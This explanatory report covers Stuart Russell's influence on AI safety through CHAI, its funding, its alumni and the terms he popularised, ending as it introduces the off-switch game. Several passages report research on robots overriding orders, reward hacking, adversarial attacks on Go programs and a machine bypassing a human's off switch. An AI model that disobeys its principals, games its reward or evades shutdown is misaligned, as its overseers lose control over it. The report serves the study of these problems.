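# Stuart Russell's influence on AI safety through students, terms and institutions

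## Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the most prominent academics to warn about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many students first saw his name on the cover of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2020) on the research center he directs. Russell also cites a 2016 survey in the journal *Nature* that ranked it first among roughly 80,000 computer science textbooks by number of courses using it.

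Russell studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty. For most of the next three decades he did mainstream AI research on machine learning, reasoning under uncertainty, planning and tracking many moving objects at once. From 2008 to 2011 he also held a post in neurological surgery at UC San Francisco, where he worked on monitoring patients in intensive care. His early research included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from a person's behavior what that person is trying to achieve. This later became the basis of his work on safety.

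The concern behind that work is that a machine given the wrong fixed objective will pursue it against our interests. Russell's everyday example in 2020 was the social media feed, whose algorithm has the fixed objective of maximizing "engagement". He blames that objective for pushing users towards extremes. The larger fear is that people will make the same mistake with a machine capable enough to resist correction.

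Researchers consider this worry part of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Alignment is a narrower term that means making an AI system's behavior serve what people want. The two terms differ, though people often use them interchangeably. For example, a chatbot that helps a terrorist build a weapon is doing what its user wants but is still a safety problem.

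Besides making the argument, Russell influenced the field by founding a center, supervising students, putting terms into circulation and bringing a mainstream scientist's reputation to the subject. Documents establish some of this influence. The rest is credit given by colleagues, funders or the center itself, and the two are easy to confuse. Russell's influence through the center is the easiest to document.

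### Who founded it and who paid

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) began at Berkeley in August 2016. Its launch notice, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (CHAI, 2016), mainly announces a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had begun working on the risks of advanced AI. Russell led the center. He was joined by the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths from Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the plan as training AI systems to understand what a human really wants, rather than relying on the initial programming as older methods did.

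Open Philanthropy explained the grant in a text that Berkeley staff reviewed before publication. The funder expected a center to make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let people already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. Russell himself was another reason for the grant, because he seemed to the funder more focused on these risks "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware".

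Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center's reputation was reasonably good. This was a cautious forecast for so large a grant, partly because the grant would cover only some of the center's potential spending. It came to about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million annually in later years. Other funders would have to make up the difference, and Open Philanthropy knew of none likely to offer substantial money soon. Russell's other support was about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust spread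 over ten years. Most of that money was already allocated. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for an answer.

CHAI probably exists at Berkeley because of Russell, but its timing and scale were probably due to its funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a center without substantial new money, and talks about a center became concrete only after the funder had made AI risk a major priority for 2016. Its case for funding the center, however, relied heavily on Russell himself.

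More funding followed in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*. The recipient was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organization that collaborates with the center. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a November 2019 grant of $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy reports that a further $1,126,160 went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for a computing cluster.

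The largest grant was the 2021 renewal, which Open Philanthropy lists at $11,955,246 over five years, a figure that reflects a change made in April 2024. Open Philanthropy says the grant was meant to expand research and student training. The five grants total about $19 million. The renewal was more than twice the original grant, which suggests that the funder was satisfied, but it averages $2.4 million a year, about a third of what Russell had said the center could eventually use.

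### How the center trains people

CHAI's doctoral students enroll in the university's ordinary programs, as the center does not award degrees. CHAI adds supervision, seminars, courses and internships. At Berkeley, the center is part of the Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) lab.

Professors at the center often supervise students jointly. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, had Russell, Dragan and Abbeel as advisers while he worked out the center's first formal models, so calling him "Russell's student" is accurate but incomplete. The center also holds two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Speakers from outside Berkeley have included Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Catherine Olsson, then of OpenAI.

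Russell and Dragan taught the first graduate course, Human-Compatible AI, in spring 2016, some months before the center existed, so a little of this training would have happened without the grant. In fall 2018 Russell taught Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence with Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had become CHAI's first research scientist that March, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In spring 2020 he taught the third course, Foundations for Beneficial AI, with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. It was mainly about how to make decisions on behalf of many people at once. The courses also served as recruitment. Jaime Fernández Fisac, later a professor at Princeton, became interested in CHAI's work by attending the 2016 course.

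Graduate students also select and mentor the center's interns, and the mentors told CHAI that this improved their management skills and helped their own research. But they rated what they learned informally, from one another, from disagreement, and from working alongside the rest of BAIR, above all the formal activities. This reflects well on the center as an institution, but it also makes Russell's own contribution harder to isolate.

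In 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them PhD students) and 5 staff. Russell wrote that BAIR's admissions committee, on which several CHAI faculty sit, was seeing more applicants mention the center, but he gave no count. A record six new PhD students joined that fall to study with Russell and Dragan.

Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) repeats the 2020 head count word for word, so it doesn't show the center's size in 2022. It also reports 54 papers and six completed doctorates in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The number of new doctorates was probably five, because one of the six job destinations listed, Oregon State University, matches Karthika Mohan, a postdoc who already had a doctorate from UCLA. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) lists 32 papers by student researchers and four doctorates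 for the following year, with graduates going to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, BAIR and a new safety research organization, FAR.AI. This is a normal graduation rate for a center with about 25 doctoral students. If CHAI had an unusual effect on the field, it came from where those few people went and what they did there.

### The annual workshop

CHAI's workshop reaches people outside Berkeley. It began in May 2017 with 30 participants and grew to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. The organizers invited people whom earlier participants recommended and added some newcomers each year. Nearly 145 people attended in June 2022 at Asilomar, a conference ground on the California coast, according to CHAI (2022). Attendance passed 200 in June 2024, the highest to that date, according to CHAI (2024).

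Rising workshop attendance is weak evidence of influence, because the whole field grew over those years and a well-connected meeting would have grown with it. CHAI has one stronger piece of evidence: a little over 50% of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop.

This number comes from the center's own progress report on its achievements. Russell did not say how many participants answered, what counted as significant, or what anyone changed. The report came out that September, so participants were describing the effects of a recent event, and earlier guests had picked them for their interest in the subject. A good workshop would probably have some effect on such a group. The figure suggests that many participants found the meeting useful, but it does not show that CHAI redirected half of them.

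In October 2022, CHAI held a smaller workshop for people outside its usual community. The National Science Foundation paid for it, making it CHAI's first government-funded workshop. The 51 attendees included specialists in control theory, programming languages and safety engineering, along with people from law, defense and health care. Their task was to develop a research agenda for AI systems that engineers could verify were safe.

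### Institutions beyond CHAI

Russell's most ambitious project since CHAI is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November, according to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian body. IASEAI aims to ensure that AI systems are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically. It promotes technical research to that end and presses governments for enforceable rules because it believes the industry cannot regulate itself.

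Russell was the association's president when it held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before a government summit on AI in the same city. The program had over 40 talks, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote by video. The association closed the conference with a ten-point call to action that included a demand for more publicly funded research.

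The second conference was also held in Paris, at UNESCO House, from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* put attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. AAAI, the main scientific society for AI in the United States, handles publication of the accepted papers, so academics can gain a publication that counts on their CVs.

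IASEAI has more than 2,000 members. One of its committees includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who are associated more with AI ethics than with the debate about losing control of machines. CHAI's early workshops focused on existential risk and did not seek such a broad coalition. IASEAI's money comes from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1,850,000, and the institute added $1,950,000 in July 2026. Russell has served on the institute's advisory board, and it was already funding his research before CHAI opened.

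Russell has also been the first director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public since 2022, according to CHAI's *Our People*. The center covers the ethics of science in general, so it relates to AI safety only indirectly.

Russell spends much of his remaining time talking to governments. The log for early 2023 alone lists a meeting at 10 Downing Street, sessions with the staff of several US senators and repeated calls with negotiators of the European Union's AI Act. Russell and the center's staff described his role as "instrumental" in getting recommender systems, the software that picks what people see online, into the Act's high-risk class. That is the center's own account of his influence, and the Act as adopted in 2024 does not list recommender systems in that class.

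### CHAI in 2026

The center is still running after ten years, though its finances are hard to assess from outside. Its five-year grant from 2021 ends in 2026, and it is unclear what will replace it. Mark Nitzberg is executive director and Sarah Otis is assistant director. In September 2026 CHAI listed ten faculty members and seven research fellows, five of whom had Russell as a mentor or collaborator. The list is a poor guide to who is active, however, since its entry for the psychologist Tania Lombrozo still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as a future event.

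Russell has signed major international appeals on AI as an individual. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. He later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for going ahead. Over 130,000 people have signed the statement. In February 2026, Bove (2026) reported a further warning from Russell that the big technology companies were gambling recklessly with the future of the human species.

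CHAI's most visible activity is still its workshop. For the tenth, from 4 to 7 June 2026 at Asilomar, the organizers planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). People without a recommendation could also secure a place by having a poster accepted. Russell's research program has become one subject among many at the workshop. The call for posters listed his themes, such as provably beneficial AI, alongside the safety of large language models, interpretability (the study of how trained models work internally) and AI governance. The June 2025 program was similarly mixed. CHAI scheduled a talk by Cassidy Laidlaw on solving assistance games at larger scale. Assistance games are the center's signature model of a machine that learns what a person wants. The next day had a session on "model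 organisms of misalignment", AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them.

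## Five researchers from the center and what they did next

Five of the best-known researchers to come through CHAI are Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah, Smitha Milli, Adam Gleave and Andrew Critch. Russell supervised some of them closely, but Critch already had a doctorate when he arrived.

### Dylan Hadfield-Menell

Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013, three years before CHAI opened, with a master's degree from MIT. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, a page of early student profiles, his research turned towards AI safety at Berkeley. With Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, he wrote the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, which model a machine that is unsure what people want.

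His next idea was inverse reward design. Programmers often tell a machine what to do by writing a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. They write it with certain situations in mind, and the machine later meets others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the machine treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. The machine assumes that the designer chose a formula that works well in training:

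P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behavior that the stated reward produces in training, and β is the designer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

They tried this in a small grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and trains it on maps that contain no lava. The test maps are 5% lava. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight through the lava, because nobody gave it a sensible score. With inverse reward design, the robot works out that any score for lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so it can't rely on the formula's score for lava. It plans for the worst plausible case and goes around. The method also worked when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about which squares were targets.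 The robot went to a square that both identified as a target.

A robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, a weakness that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. They also did not test any human designers. They expected the solution to be a machine that asks the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Sören Mindermann, Shah, Gleave and Hadfield-Menell, followed this up. The idea also reached researchers outside Berkeley. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a way to reduce reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what its designer intended.

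MIT hired Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor in 2021. Russell wrote in a 2020 report that, as far as CHAI knew, he was the first person hired to the faculty of a major university whose job talk focused on misalignment risks "and the new model". The new model is CHAI's own approach, so the claim doesn't cover job talks about misalignment risks alone. Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to his own page. The group studies the internals of AI systems, how to learn reliably from human feedback, and the social structures needed to oversee AI. It recruits its own doctoral students, who are a second generation of Russell's academic descendants.

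### Rohin Shah

Shah started his PhD in 2014 in programming languages, working on software that writes other software. He moved to CHAI in fall 2017, where Russell and Dragan supervised him. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he was already convinced that building safe AI was important when he joined.

His best-known paper from those years, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), starts from the observation that people have usually arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor, someone has been walking around it, and that person probably cares about the vase, even if nobody tells the robot so. For each set of preferences a person might have, the paper's algorithm calculates how likely that person would have been to leave the room in its present state,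 adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there. It then picks the preferences that make the present state most likely.

In small simulated worlds, the algorithm avoided the vase and a fragile toy train. It also found two apples in a basket, inferred that someone wanted apples picked, and picked more without instruction. Two rival methods that penalize change did not pick the apples. But the algorithm broke a vase far from the person's usual route, which the rival methods left intact. An intact vase that nobody would have walked near gives no evidence that anyone cares about it. The algorithm also needed to know how its world worked and which features mattered. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the hand-picked features with learned ones.

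Russell did not co-write the 2019 paper, but a year after its publication his report said that Shah's research contributions, and that paper in particular, were "likely to be considered foundational". This praise came from Shah's own center.

Shah may have influenced more people through the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest he founded. By September 2020 it had over 1,700 subscribers, a Mandarin edition and a team of 12, which had summarized almost 1,500 papers. Relevant work appeared in journals, on forums and in blog posts, so a newcomer could learn a lot from one reliable guide.

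Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from ours. This is a calmer view than Russell's. It is also calmer than that of Josh Engels, who left DeepMind's AGI safety team and warned that AI could do "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

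Shah still works with Dragan, who is also at DeepMind. In September 2026 they published an essay criticizing a decline in how openly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows its reasoning, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). They argued that competition weakens companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent from the start.

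### Smitha Milli

Milli was a Berkeley undergraduate when they began working with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), their first paper together, models a person giving a robot an order in each round. The robot does not know exactly what the person wants, but it can learn from the orders and refuse them.

They proved that the best possible robot will obey a person every time only if that person never makes mistakes. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that works out the person's underlying preferences and acts on them does better on average than one that obeys blindly, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, the robot gains most from disobeying when the person errs most.

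The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person, which no real robot will have. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that just follows orders. As Milli and colleagues write, "The autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, so it is safer to include too much than too little. The researchers also found that, with one standard method of estimating preferences, a robot should almost always follow the first order it receives, so a refusal at that point suggests that its model is missing something.

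This is awkward for Russell's approach, which relies on a machine's uncertainty to make it defer to people. That uncertainty shrinks as the machine learns, and a machine with a bad model can become confident too early. Russell also concluded in his report that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, cites the paper.

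Milli's doctoral advisers were Dragan and Moritz Hardt, not Russell, according to Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli*. Milli's later work measures systems that millions of people already use. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

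The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers liked the algorithm's choices a little more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

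CHAI paid for this study, which partly supports Russell's complaint about social media feeds. Twitter's algorithm chose angrier and more partisan material than users would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow, though Milli's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But a snapshot of ten tweets cannot show whether such feeds push users towards extremes, as Russell believes they do. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarization after up to three months.

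Milli is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's research lab, according to Foresight Institute. Milli works on how AI can serve people with differing values and how groups can govern it.

### Adam Gleave

Gleave did his PhD under Russell from 2017 to 2023, after a master's at Cambridge. He mainly researched adversarial policies, which are programs trained to make another program fail. In a 2020 paper with Russell and others, he showed that an opponent whose behavior looks almost random can defeat a seemingly robust program in a simulated contest.

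Two years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) published a better-known attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponent had access to the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not to the network's internal settings. The first version got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

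The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second attacker. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring at once. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Yet it lost even to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The weakness remained after KataGo was trained against the attack.

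In his 2023 report, Russell took this as vivid evidence that such programs do not really "understand" Go. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a system can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness a person can exploit. Even that matters for safety, because people may trust a system because of its average performance.

Gleave is co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that develops new research agendas in alignment, according to Foresight Institute. The Go paper lists FAR.AI as an affiliation for five of its eleven authors. According to its website, FAR.AI also runs events for leaders in AI and programs to build the field. Its head of community, Vael Gates, is another CHAI alum.

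### Andrew Critch

Critch has the weakest claim to be Russell's protégé. He earned a mathematics PhD at Berkeley in 2013, helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches decision-making, and traded stocks. He then spent two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on the dangers of advanced AI long before CHAI existed. He came to CHAI as a colleague and brought unfinished work, including a proof that two programs with limited computing power can reliably cooperate if each can inspect the other. MIRI researchers had conjectured the result, and Critch published it from CHAI in 2019.

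He, Russell and Nishant Desai worked out how one AI system could act for several people who hold different beliefs about the world. His most ambitious work at CHAI was a 2020 report with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES. It examines how 29 areas of AI research bear on the risk of human extinction.

ARCHES also introduced the term "prepotence" for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. A system could be prepotent without being smarter than people at everything, so the danger could come before superintelligence. Critch and Krueger thought researchers had neglected the risk from interactions among many AI systems, each of which might be safe by itself. Russell reported that work on this risk would be a significant part of the center's future agenda, so here Critch was influencing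 Russell's center.

Critch also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university groups with hiring and administration and employs Russell's executive assistant. Since 2022 he has worked full-time running Encultured AI, which Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch* describes as a small video game company. The company has since moved into health care under the name HealthcareAgents. He remains a part-time research scientist at CHAI.

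### Other alumni

CHAI's people page lists these other alumni. Some of them may have moved, as the page is often out of date.

| Name | Advisers CHAI names | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | None | Center for AI Safety (director) |
| Lawrence Chan | Dragan and Russell | METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Daniel Filan | Russell | MATS, a training program for safety researchers |
| Jaime Fisac | Dragan and Griffiths | Princeton University |
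| Sam Toyer | Russell | OpenAI, model safety team |
| Michael Dennis | None | Google DeepMind |

Four of the six work at safety organizations or on a company's safety team, which is not surprising for graduates of a center devoted to AI safety.

### Did CHAI change them or attract them?

CHAI both attracted people who already cared about AI safety and drew others into the field, but the evidence for attraction is stronger. Shah had already decided to work on AI safety before he joined, and Critch had already worked in the field. Filan co-wrote a paper in 2016 on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals, with Tom Everitt, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, none of them at CHAI. The growing number of applicants who mentioned CHAI also suggests that people came because they cared about the subject.

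Hadfield-Menell is the best example of a researcher who changed direction. He arrived to do other research, and his interests shifted while Russell was one of his advisers. That shift began before CHAI opened, so his advisers deserve more of the credit than the center does. Milli is the next best example, because according to Russell's report, the center's courses helped interest Milli in its work. CHAI had an obvious reason to claim this, but an undergraduate would plausibly be easier to influence than a mathematician with a job at MIRI.

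A center can still make a big difference by attracting people who are already worried about AI. When Shah wanted to leave programming languages research, CHAI gave him a place to work on AI safety without leaving Berkeley. He might have ended up at DeepMind anyway, but getting there would probably have been harder.

The co-supervisors, especially Dragan, also deserve much of the credit. Of the six main works described here (inverse reward design, the preferences paper, the obedience paper, the Twitter study, the Go attack and ARCHES), Dragan co-wrote four and Russell three. Dragan advised Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Milli, and is now Shah's colleague. Gleave's work is the most clearly tied to Russell, who supervised him and co-wrote three papers with him in the year to May 2023 alone.

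The five have mostly kept Russell's concern about AI, but none now works mainly on assistance games, his proposed solution. Hadfield-Menell is the closest, since learning reliably from human feedback is a version of the same problem, but his group also works on many other things. Milli still studies the gap between what people do and what they want, though on real platforms and without Russell's formal model. Gleave looks for weaknesses in existing systems, Shah tries to make large models safe and transparent, and Critch runs a company.

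## The terms Russell put into circulation

Russell's former students mostly moved on from his formal models, but some of his vocabulary stayed in use. Four terms are closely associated with him: "value alignment", "human compatible", "standard model" and "assistance game". "Alignment", the short form of "value alignment", is now an everyday word in AI. The other three are still used mostly by Russell and the people who build on his work.

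### Value alignment

Russell's earliest known use of the term "value alignment" is in a comment he wrote for the website Edge in November 2014. He was responding to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which argued that fear of machines taking over was a new kind of religion. Russell replied that a machine that was good at making decisions and had the wrong goal would be dangerous even if it was not conscious. If the goal covers only some of the things people care about, he wrote, the machine will often push the rest to extremes. He wanted researchers to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and called the difficulty of achieving this the value alignment problem.

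It is less clear that Russell coined the term "alignment". A member of MIRI's staff later recalled that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field. MIRI wrote "Friendly AI" in its research agenda on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November, which fits this account. But MIRI had already written about AI "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and Russell reportedly told an audience some years later that he had not coined the name of the problem. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) credits him with "value alignment problem" on a project page, but Russell's own centre, CHAI, was one of the project's two lead teams. Russell probably took a word that was already in occasional use and made it the name of a problem.

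MIRI also deserves some credit for "alignment", the shorter form that caught on. It dropped "value" to avoid suggesting that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. Russell kept "value alignment". His grant from the Future of Life Institute was for a project called "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*), and the institute described value alignment as one of the main subjects of his new center.

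The word "values" led people to expect a theory of ethics. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell responded to an essay arguing that AI must respect many different belief systems. He did not disagree, but pointed out that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. He was concerned with human survival, which he did not consider a moral dilemma.

By 2026 he had doubts about "alignment" too. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Russell discussed the decision in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview,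 he said that he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it. He thinks it leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine perfectly aligned with us that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also objected to treating alignment as a job that engineers finish once.

This fits his technical work, in which a machine is dangerous if it is certain it knows what we want. But Russell is partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because his phrase "provably aligned with human values" sounds like a description of a machine that has our values exactly right.

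### Human compatible

"Human-compatible AI" was the title of the spring 2016 course before it became part of the center's name. It means AI that people can keep under control even when it makes decisions at least as well as they do.

Russell used the phrase again in the title of his book *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* (2019), which he wrote for general readers, policymakers and other AI researchers. The book proposes three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behavior. The book also covers bias, employment, surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his 2020 report, Russell wrote that one of the book's goals was to begin converting AI researchers to a new way of thinking.

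The book spread the phrase somewhat beyond computer science. UCLA's sociology department organized a day-long symposium on it, and the American Political Science Association held a special session on it in 2020. Still, "human compatible" mainly refers to Russell's book and center. Researchers usually call a system that does what people want "aligned."

### The standard model

Russell uses "standard model" to mean the usual way of building AI, in which people choose a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner looks for the shortest route to a destination. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its designers decide what earns a reward. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Russell (2022) finds the same approach in other fields. Control theorists, for example, minimize cost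 functions, and economists maximize welfare.

The term appears in *Human Compatible* and then in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2020). The textbook's 2010 edition had already warned about bad objectives, with the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and so keeps dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The fourth edition goes much further. According to Russell, it describes the risks of the standard model at length, sets out the principles of his alternative and includes most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. Many universities use the textbook, so this is probably the widest audience that Russell's less popular terms have had, although that doesn't tell us how many courses teach those pages.

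The *Daedalus* essay more bluntly calls the standard model "a mistake". Russell argues that it is reasonable to call people intelligent when they achieve their own objectives, but that we want machines to achieve ours, which they cannot see. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine could not be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly.

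This had a technical excuse. If a machine can never learn more about its objective, it loses nothing by averaging over all the possible objectives and treating the average as its goal. The excuse fails once the machine can ask a question or watch what someone does, because it may then do better by waiting to learn more.

Today's chatbots fit the description only partly. Companies train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a program learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce responses the program scores highly. Nobody writes the objective by hand, but the chatbot still learns to maximize a score. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF does not encourage the chatbot to stay uncertain about what the user wants.

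Russell was still using "standard model" in the October 2026 interview. The term has a drawback, since physicists already use it for their theory of elementary particles.

### Assistance games

The assistance game is Russell's replacement for the standard model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. By 2020 CHAI was using the name "assistance game".

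The game has two players, a human and a machine. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, h for the human and m for the machine. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, h, m; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The machine doesn't, and starts with only a probability for each value θ might have. The two players do best by choosing their strategies to maximize

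E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ]

This is the expected total reward over all time steps t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The machine is trying to maximize a reward that it cannot see, so it has a reason to learn about θ, and the human has a reason to teach it. The human's reason to teach is the main difference from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the machine watches someone who acts as if it weren't there. The machine also doesn't copy the human's desires. For example, a robot that sees you reach for coffee in the morning should learn to bring you coffee rather than to want some itself.

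One of the paper's examples shows why teaching matters. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more, and the robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

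A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each, they would lose 0.02, but a robot that understood the signal would make 50 of each, worth 50.

The idea of a machine helping someone whose goal it cannot see is older than CHAI. Fern and colleagues described it in 2014 as a "hidden-goal" decision problem, but they treated the human as part of the machine's environment, so the human in their model had no reason to teach the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player. They proved that the machine can base its decisions on the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without tracking the whole history. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with two cooperating players and hidden information,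 though it can still be very hard.

### The off-switch game

The best-known assistance game is about whether a machine will let someone turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a version in which a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

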